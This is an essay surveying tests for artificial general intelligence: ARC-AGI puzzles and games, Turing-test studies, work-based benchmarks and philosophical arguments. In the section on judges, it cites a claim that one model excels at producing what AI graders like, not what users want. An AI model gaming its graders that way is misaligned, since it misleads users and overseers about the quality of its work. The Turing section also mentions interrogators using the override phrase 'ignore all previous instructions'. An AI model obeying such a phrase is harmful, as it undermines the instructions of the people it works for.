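Chollet's 2019 paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, no larger than 30 by 30 squares. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains several blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the closed outlines have turned solid red and the others are unchanged. Most people see the rule after two examples because they already know what "inside" means. The next task has a different rule, so memorizing this one doesn't help.

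ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each task. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the original.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions or stated goals, so the player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

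Scores depend on how many actions the system takes the first time it plays a game. If people complete a level in 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 percent, for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more because even a random player sometimes completes the first one.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means only that each game met this standard. The human action count for a level comes only from people who completed it, so a score of 100 percent means matching those people, and many ordinary adults would score lower.

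The score also leaves out much of what Chollet's definition includes. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them. The score doesn't account for training either, in which a language model reads far more than any child hears or reads. A person's typical attempt lasts about seven minutes, so the games don't show whether a system would still remember a week later what it had learned.

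### Eighteen months of scores

In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on the test of the same name. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster, from 0.5 percent for the best of the four models tested at its launch to 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra eight months later.

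That last figure comes from the adapted harness, which uses the model developer's own memory features to keep the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chose to write. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes a standard score of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

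| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
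| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation had expected machines to need much more trial and error than people, even in games they won. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. Its notes reduced each game to a compact code of objects, positions and planned moves. But Astra cost more than the human players. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

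Rising scores are good evidence of faster learning only if they don't come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation believes such practice did raise scores on the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, referred to the numbers by the colors that ARC uses for them, although nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or colors. The foundation designed the private games in version 3 to differ from the public ones so that this kind of practice would be less useful.

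Training on similar games may still have helped Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the model improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games created by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Two games are too few to settle the question, but comparing familiar with unfamiliar mechanics is a sensible way to study it, and someone could repeat the comparison with many more games.

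### Which system passed?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from the same model playing the same set of private games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presents the gap as a reason to discount the higher score, which would be right if the harness contained the solutions. Some harnesses do contain a lot of help, and the scores they produce partly measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote them. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another.

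The adapted harness, by contrast, supplies no strategies for the games, only the model's own earlier thinking. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning effort setting, including none. With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2 percent) than at the low setting (17.5 percent). The standard harness discards private reasoning but keeps replies, so Astra may have done better with reasoning off because it did more of its working in the reply.

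Since people remember their earlier moves, the adapted harness is arguably closer to the conditions under which people set the human baseline. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This seems reasonable, since knowing what to write down for later is useful, and a model that can't do it will struggle whenever its other memory fails.

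The system that passed was Astra combined with a particular kind of memory. Reports of the result should mention that memory, because the same model might not pass without it. The choice of harness can also change which model looks more capable. In November, Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points with the standard harness and slightly behind it with the adapted one.

### Easy for humans, hard for AI

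*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design rule for every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Chollet turned this rule into a criterion for AGI in a December 2024 post about o3's results on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

The rule has an advantage over any fixed test, because developers can't train for tasks that nobody has invented yet. It also explains why the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and could still say so after a model saturated it. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A set of short games tests very few of those skills, so the designers have to look for new tasks once a model masters the games.

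One good task shows that the rule has not been met, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so a sceptic can always ask for more time to search. In practice, observers would have to agree on how hard people should search, which means choosing a threshold after all.

Like requiring full marks on a battery of tests, the rule could exclude a system that deserves to pass, because a single permanent weakness comparable to blindness would make it fail. A system could also satisfy the rule without being able to learn a profession, because the rule covers only what people find easy, and learning a profession takes people years of effort.

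ARC Prize's plans for its next tests suggest that tasks that are easy for people may be getting harder to find, at least in the style it has used so far. It is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Most people would find both extremely hard, so failing a test of either would not be evidence under Chollet's rule, though the test could still be valuable.

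Some simple tasks still trip up AI, in a sense. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that look trivial. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave them to 18 models.

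The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the models' average score fell to 85.8 percent. Repetition alone would explain much of that drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100 percent. The best models therefore sometimes fail tasks on this exam, but they can apparently do every kind of task it contains.

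Whether this satisfies the stopping rule depends on what "hard" means. If it means that a system can't do the task, the exam contains no examples for the best models. There may be many if it means that a system is less reliable than a person, but people miscount mugs too, and a fair comparison would ask them the same questions repeatedly. The error rates are also weak evidence of how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

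Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam opened with a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail. If the entrants find only occasional errors, that will be modest evidence that such tasks are running out. Tasks that unfold over days would be a better place to look than single questions, since people easily remember a colleague's preferences from one week to the next.

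Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Chollet's definition is about acquiring skills, and he considers low-level sensory abilities too specific to be of interest in a test of general intelligence. A system that learned every new game as fast as a person but misread neon signs could therefore do well by his definition and still fail his stopping rule.

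## Testing by questioning and by real work

Developers can prepare a model for a published test by training it on similar questions. Two kinds of proposed test make this harder because they have no fixed list of questions. In one, a judge asks the system anything that might be revealing. In the other, the system does work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do.

### Turing's imitation game

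Alan Turing made the best-known proposal of this kind in 1950. He began with the question "can machines think?", but considered it "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman sit in another room and send written answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

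Writing hides the machine's body and voice, so the interrogator can judge it only by its answers. The interrogator can also ask about almost any subject, from poetry to arithmetic, and will soon identify a machine that knows only one. Turing suggested that if people could not tell the machine from the human, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

In the same paper, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Some people have since treated this forecast as a threshold, so a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of interrogators. Others set the threshold at 50 percent, the rate expected if interrogators were only guessing.

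### The 2025 result

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes games played by 126 students and by 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen. Both tried to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the person. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

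One of the four AI systems was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that builds its replies from keywords in the user's messages. If interrogators couldn't tell even ELIZA from a person, they were probably guessing. The other three were language models, each given a short prompt to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, the prompt also gave two of the models the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a period and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human.

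| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people it played against, by a margin too large to be chance. At a 30 percent threshold, GPT-4.5 and Llama also passed without the persona, except among the students.

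Few observers took this as proof that AGI had arrived. Jones and Bergen themselves call the game a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They could ask about anything, but most didn't look for the limits of the system's abilities. The most accurate interrogators said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried a known trick such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions.

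Knowing a lot could count against a player. Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a player to be human because it didn't know something. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. To win, a machine has to hide any ability that ordinary people lack, which is odd to require of a system with general intelligence.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, although instructions about slang and punctuation can hardly have made the model more intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in each game it won. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 can imitate people in a short chat, but it reveals little about the breadth of its abilities.

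Ordinary people should also pass any test for general intelligence, but they often failed this one. One player has to lose each game, and the person lost 73 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona. A score that high does not show that the two were indistinguishable, because an interrogator who had learned to pick the less convincing player as the human would have been right in nearly three games out of four.

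Five minutes is also too short to reveal some important weaknesses. GPT-5, which came out later that year, scored zero for long-term memory storage on the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, but a chat of eight messages doesn't require that ability. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, reserved its top award of $100,000 for a harder version of the test. According to MIRI, a program would probably have had to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and pictures. No program had won that award when the contest ended in 2019. Some forecasters use a longer, adversarial version of the test, though some philosophers object that a machine could pass a test of any length by looking up stored replies.

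### In defense of Turing

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces most criticisms of the test to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA and in 1966 described it as a form of Turing's test. Weizenbaum wanted to see how simple a program could be and still appear intelligent. The Loebner Prize continued this approach, and the program PC Therapist won it in each of its first three years. Turing, by contrast, wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to imitate human intelligence. In a 1951 lecture he said that arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Gonçalves concludes that a machine built specifically to pass the test does not qualify.

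Turing chose non-expert judges partly because he expected experts to overlook intelligence in machines, since people who can explain how a machine works are rarely tempted to call it intelligent. This is close to what researchers now call the AI effect, in which people believe a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide it never did. Turing also wanted the test to register a change in public opinion, which experts might be too close to the subject to notice. Critics often say he should have chosen experts because they are harder to fool, but Gonçalves shows that Turing knew how readily people see intelligence in machines. Turing wrote in 1948 that playing chess against a machine felt like playing against something alive.

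Gonçalves reads the imitation game mainly as a thought experiment that Turing adapted to answer his critics. Turing had been happy to use chess as a test until Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected that chess was bound by rules and that the real challenge was language. This reading is a persuasive defense of Turing, but it doesn't make the game a good criterion for AGI, because a criterion has to specify the judges and the time limit, which a thought experiment can leave vague.

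Gonçalves also accepts that language models have passed, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against machines built to pass. Jones and Bergen chose their persona because it had done best in earlier trials of the game, and even their shorter prompt told the models to convince the interrogator. But the models did not learn language to win this game. Gonçalves takes their success to show that a machine can master language from patterns of use instead of handwritten rules, and asks who would have claimed beforehand that this required no intelligence.

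### A judge who sets work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps Turing's judge but drops the deception. The judge designs several days of work and keeps the plan secret until the test begins. The subject, which can be an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call center operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

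Training a system and giving it feedback over several days tests its memory and learning in a way that a short chat can't. Hiding knowledge or imitating typing errors also wouldn't help a system pass, whereas Ng says that imitating typing errors helped programs fool the Loebner judges. Developers can't tune a model to the work because nobody knows in advance what it will be. Ng believes they do tune models to published tests, at least indirectly.

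Ng doesn't say how many jobs the judge should set. One is too few, since a program that can only run a call center would pass if the judge chose call centers. A system that can do half of the jobs a judge might pick would have a 50 percent chance of passing a test with one job, but only a 0.1 percent chance of passing a test that required success at ten. The ten-job test is too strict, however, because a system that could do 90 percent of jobs would fail it about 65 percent of the time. A fair test would need many jobs and a passing threshold below 100 percent, and each job would take days of a judge's time.

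Ng hopes the test will reduce hype, and says it would be good if every AI system failed. Ng argues that a company whose system did pass would at least have built something very valuable.

### Whole jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had earlier suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", an approach MIRI also leaned towards. According to MIRI, Nilsson first required AI programs to perform the jobs people ordinarily do. He later required only that they be able to fully automate economically important jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy whip making did.

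The coffee test is much smaller in scale and requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. MIRI traces it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever do this. Goertzel and colleagues later turned his prediction into a test. Each kitchen is different, so the robot can't rely on a memorized routine.

OpenAI's Charter sets a broader standard, requiring a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". To test for this, testers could divide each occupation on a government list into tasks and weight each task by the wages employers pay for it. They would then give the tasks to people who do them for a living and to the system, which would work without human help. The system would be an AGI if it beat the typical worker at tasks worth more than half of all wages.

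The wages should come from a fixed year before the system was available, because employers stop paying people for work that machines do cheaply. Office clerks once earned a living by doing sums, but that work almost vanished from the wage bill after offices adopted calculators. If testers updated the weights every year, AI systems could take over one kind of work after another without ever reaching half.

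The result also depends on whether testers count tasks or whole jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten equally valuable tasks, and a system outperforms people at nine in each job. It does 90 percent of the work, so it meets the Charter's standard. But it can't fully automate any job, so it fails Nilsson's test.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, but points out that the definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

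No single person could outperform human workers at most kinds of work. The US government's classification has more than 800 occupations, and someone who learned a new one every year for 40 years would learn less than 5 percent of them. The Charter's wording therefore compares one system with a whole workforce of specialists. MIRI replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. But then a new AGI might fail until it has had time to learn the jobs, as a bright school leaver would.

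### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a procedure like this to freelance work done on a computer. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished product. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, and together they cost $143,991.

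The AI system receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every requirement and still not be of professional quality.

Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025. The best of the six systems they tested, an agent called Manus, succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded at 1.7 percent. Some systems delivered corrupted or empty files, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* compared these results with the Charter's definition and concluded that GPT-5 was nowhere close to AGI.

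Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Brockman to say "we're there," therefore failed almost four-fifths of the projects. If 50 percent on the index were the threshold for AGI, Fable 5.2 would be less than nine points short.

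But completing half of these projects would not mean a system could do half of all valuable work, because the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that even a system with a perfect score might do worse than people at the work they excluded.

In another way the index is demanding, because it compares the system with a different specialist on each project. A freelancer who had mastered one of the 23 categories and knew nothing about the others would succeed at about 4 percent of the projects, if the projects were spread evenly across the categories. By this measure Fable 5.2 is much broader than a typical freelancer, although it is less reliable than most freelancers in their own fields.

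### Work at Epoch AI

A freelance project comes with a complete brief, but employees often have to find out what they need to know. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has therefore tested models on its own work. In the first trial, in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave an AI some of his tasks, such as rebuilding the web interface for an economic model with over 40 parameters. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho counts a task as completed only if he would want to use the result, and by that standard the AI failed every task.

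In October, Epoch repeated the experiment on a larger scale, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements on average.

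In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models had met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models, however, met the standard for a contractor in analyzing a data center.

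Fable 5.2 succeeds at 41 percent of freelance projects but none of Epoch's 11 tasks. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, since a system with a 41 percent chance of success at each task would fail all 11 only about 0.3 percent of the time. More probably, Epoch's tasks are harder or its standards are higher. Its staff know exactly what they need from a piece of work, while the freelance index relies on evaluators who have to imagine a reasonable client. Epoch's result also covers only one small research organization, and a call center or an accounting firm might find the same models more or less useful.

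An average of 82 percent also doesn't mean that a model can do 82 percent of an employee's job. If every report has one serious flaw, someone still has to find and correct the flaw in each one. The model may save that person a lot of time, but it has not replaced them.

Employers also need consistent results. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test in which AI systems deal with emails, calendars and bills. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but when given each task three times, it succeeded every time on fewer than half of them. It ranked above Fable 5.2 with one harness and below it with another, so an employer choosing between the two would need to test them with the software its staff use.

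### Can judges of work be fooled?

People who judge work can make mistakes too. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment, which might not be enough to notice that an attractive building plan has a staircase in the wrong place. They agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but because almost every project failed, agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 3 percent of projects would agree about 94 percent of the time.

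Mistaken passes matter most when scores are low. Suppose a system truly succeeds at 0.5 percent of projects, and the judges mistakenly accept 2 percent of its failures. Its score will be about 2.5 percent, five times what it should be. With the same error rate, a system that truly succeeds at 40 percent will score 41.2 percent. Judging errors would therefore have to be much more common than this to explain Fable 5.2's result, though harder projects may well cause more of them. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the systems' work becomes more complex.

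Replacing human judges with AI would be cheaper but not obviously safer. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. A better check is to use the work and see what happens. A client can run the software, check the accounts or build the staircase, whereas Turing's interrogators had only their impressions. However, the most trustworthy verdicts will take the longest, because some mistakes don't appear for months.

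### Law and price

Whether a machine has a job depends on more than its ability. If the law requires a licensed human to approve building plans, architects will keep that part of their work even if a machine draws better plans. A company might also replace good workers with a worse machine because it costs less. Counting the jobs that machines already hold would therefore produce both false negatives and false positives. Profit is an even less direct sign of ability, though OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once chose $100 billion in profits as a criterion for AGI.

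Nilsson's later wording avoids this problem, because a machine only has to be capable of doing the job. The Remote Labor Index also separates ability from price. Its main score excludes the cost of running the system. A second measure, "autoflation", is the percentage a buyer would save on all 240 projects by choosing the cheapest acceptable option for each. If a freelancer charges $200 for a logo, a system that makes an equally good one for $20 saves the buyer $180. A system that does so for $300 saves nothing, but still gets full credit in the main score.

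Prices can change much faster than abilities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of Fable's cost per task. A cost difference that large could decide which model a company uses, but it isn't evidence that either is more generally intelligent. The Charter's definition doesn't mention cost, so a test based on it should report cost separately.

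### Do machines need hands?

The coffee test and the Charter's definition both include physical work, at which AI systems are still uneven. Laurente-Ticong describes a November 2026 test in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. But no model put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed only five dishes in the rack. The main difficulty was grasping objects.

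A robot that drops the coffee may fail because of its hands or control software rather than the model's intelligence. Laurente-Ticong also reports an experiment in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's account of robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under Fable 5.2's control.

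Testers could separate planning from manual skill by having a person act for the system. The person would carry a camera into an unfamiliar kitchen and follow the system's instructions for making coffee exactly, without helping in any other way. If they succeeded, the system would have shown that it can find its way around the kitchen and plan the task. People interested in general intelligence could accept that result, but those who wanted to know whether machines can do most paid work would still need to test the robot, because employers also pay for manual skill.

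### Jobs that did not exist before

A machine may also do a job without having general intelligence. MIRI gives the example of Google's driverless car. An AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, but Google made the task easier by first mapping almost every road in the country in great detail. If engineers found a similar shortcut for each job on a list, a collection of narrow programs could pass the employment test.

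Testing a system on new jobs would help expose such a collection. Mazeika and colleagues point out that people who lost arithmetic jobs to calculators could train for other work, but the calculators could not. Testers could therefore add jobs that did not exist when developers built the system, and give it the same training as a new employee, much as Ng suggests. A collection of narrow programs would fail unless its engineers wrote another program for each new job, while a system with general intelligence should be able to learn the work itself.

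## Whether any behaviour could be decisive

Test batteries, puzzles, conversations and paid work are all ways of judging a system by what it does. Some researchers think that enough of this evidence can establish general intelligence, and that we already have enough. Others think behavior can't settle the question, because a system with no intelligence at all could behave in the same way.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues defended the first view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, answer yes and reason roughly as follows.

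1. Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence, although no person knows everything or can do every task. General intelligence therefore can't require perfection or universal mastery.
2. People judge whether others have it from their conversation, behavior and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person, so the same kind of evidence should count for both.
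4. Current language models supply that evidence in mathematics, language, science, and practical and creative tasks, often more of it than people ask of one another.
5. No sharp line separates systems with general intelligence from those without it, but clear cases exist. People have it and pocket calculators don't.
6. By reasonable standards, then, some current models are AGI.

This argument uses three tiers of evidence rather than a single test, according to Erika Johnson, who described it for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in Turing's test, where GPT-4.5 had seemed human 73 percent of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues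 judged that the leading models of the time had reached the lower two tiers.

Step 5 is sound, because a man two meters tall is tall even though there is no exact height at which tallness begins. But it doesn't settle how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses, such as GPT-5's full marks for mathematics against its zero for long-term memory storage. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is not a unified capacity, and that AI will probably combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make. The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a "tangle" of abilities, so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

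Passing more tests also adds evidence only if the tests don't share a weakness. Suppose 30 percent of systems without general intelligence have a shortcut that gets them through a test as often as general intelligence would, and the other 70 percent always fail. A pass then multiplies the odds of AGI by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which raises an observer's confidence from 10 percent to 27 percent. If each of ten such tests needs a different shortcut, and having one shortcut doesn't make a system more likely to have the others, ten passes multiply the odds by more than 169,000. If the same shortcut works on all ten, ten passes still multiply the odds by only about 3.3.

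Familiarity with an enormous amount of text could help with exams in law, medicine and physics, so they may not be three separate tests. An unfamiliar game, a week in a new job and a memory test after several days would make a better set, because it is hard to think of one shortcut for all three.

### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues also reply to complaints that models invent facts and need too many examples to learn. Two other objections would exclude most current models no matter how well they scored.

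One objection is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world mostly through text and synthesized speech, was no less intelligent for it. Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found this reply too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, requiring it isn't a bias. Will Conner noted that Hawking did have a body, and that people usually require one because an intelligent system must adapt to feedback from its surroundings.

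Hawking could walk and use his hands until adulthood, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without movement. Still, Conner's reason doesn't strictly require a body, since a program that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again is adapting to feedback. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test this ability directly.

The other objection is that language models act only when someone asks them to. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only those who came with questions, and argue that a system can be intelligent without forming goals of its own. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, disagrees, arguing that in a truly new situation nobody has said what the task is. If the system can't work out what is worth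 doing, the contributor argues, a person has to choose for it, and the general intelligence belongs to that person.

Another contributor answers that reasoning models already seem to set themselves subgoals and return to them when an approach fails. Companies could build systems with more independent goals, but they have good reason not to, because they want predictable products. For a test based on work, subgoals are probably enough. Employees also get their overall aims from someone else, and good ones notice what needs doing without a list. A tester could look for this by asking a system to run a small shop for a month without further instructions.

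### Like outputs from unlike processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accuse Chen and colleagues of treating behavior as decisive and neglecting what produces it. Very different processes can lead to the same behavior. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from photographs that didn't, even when they had never seen the photographs before. Their success doesn't imply that they could reason flexibly about people in any other setting. This is a good argument against relying on one test, but a weaker one against relying on many, because more tests are the obvious way to find out what the pigeons lack.

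Marcus and his co-authors' main evidence about language models concerns judgments of news sources. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared six models with expert ratings and with human evaluators who followed the same procedure. The models often matched the experts' verdicts, but Loru and colleagues think they may have relied on associations between words instead of reasoning about context. Marcus and his co-authors report that people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when the evidence was thin or conflicting. The models tended to answer confidently even when the input described the evidence as uncertain.

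An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment*, had no new human participants. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and compared their reliability ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets, though GPT-4o mini also rated a third of the reliable ones unreliable. When the researchers supplied only the web addresses, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.78 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini.

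The models could therefore judge most outlets without reading them, presumably from what they had learned in training, so a correct verdict was poor evidence of careful reading. This doesn't show that the models lacked judgment, because a person who knows the newspapers could also judge them by their names.

Both findings came from observing behavior. Testers can measure overconfidence, for example, by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. The studies show that agreement on final verdicts is too narrow a measure, but they do not show that every behavioral measure would miss the difference. They also predate the models people now argue about.

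*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the broader claim that human and machine judgment differ in seven ways: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. It describes a language model as taking a random walk through a network of words, with each step depending on probabilities learned from text. This may describe how the model produces text, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. A model needs some way of adding, for example, to give a high probability to the right answer to a sum it has never seen.

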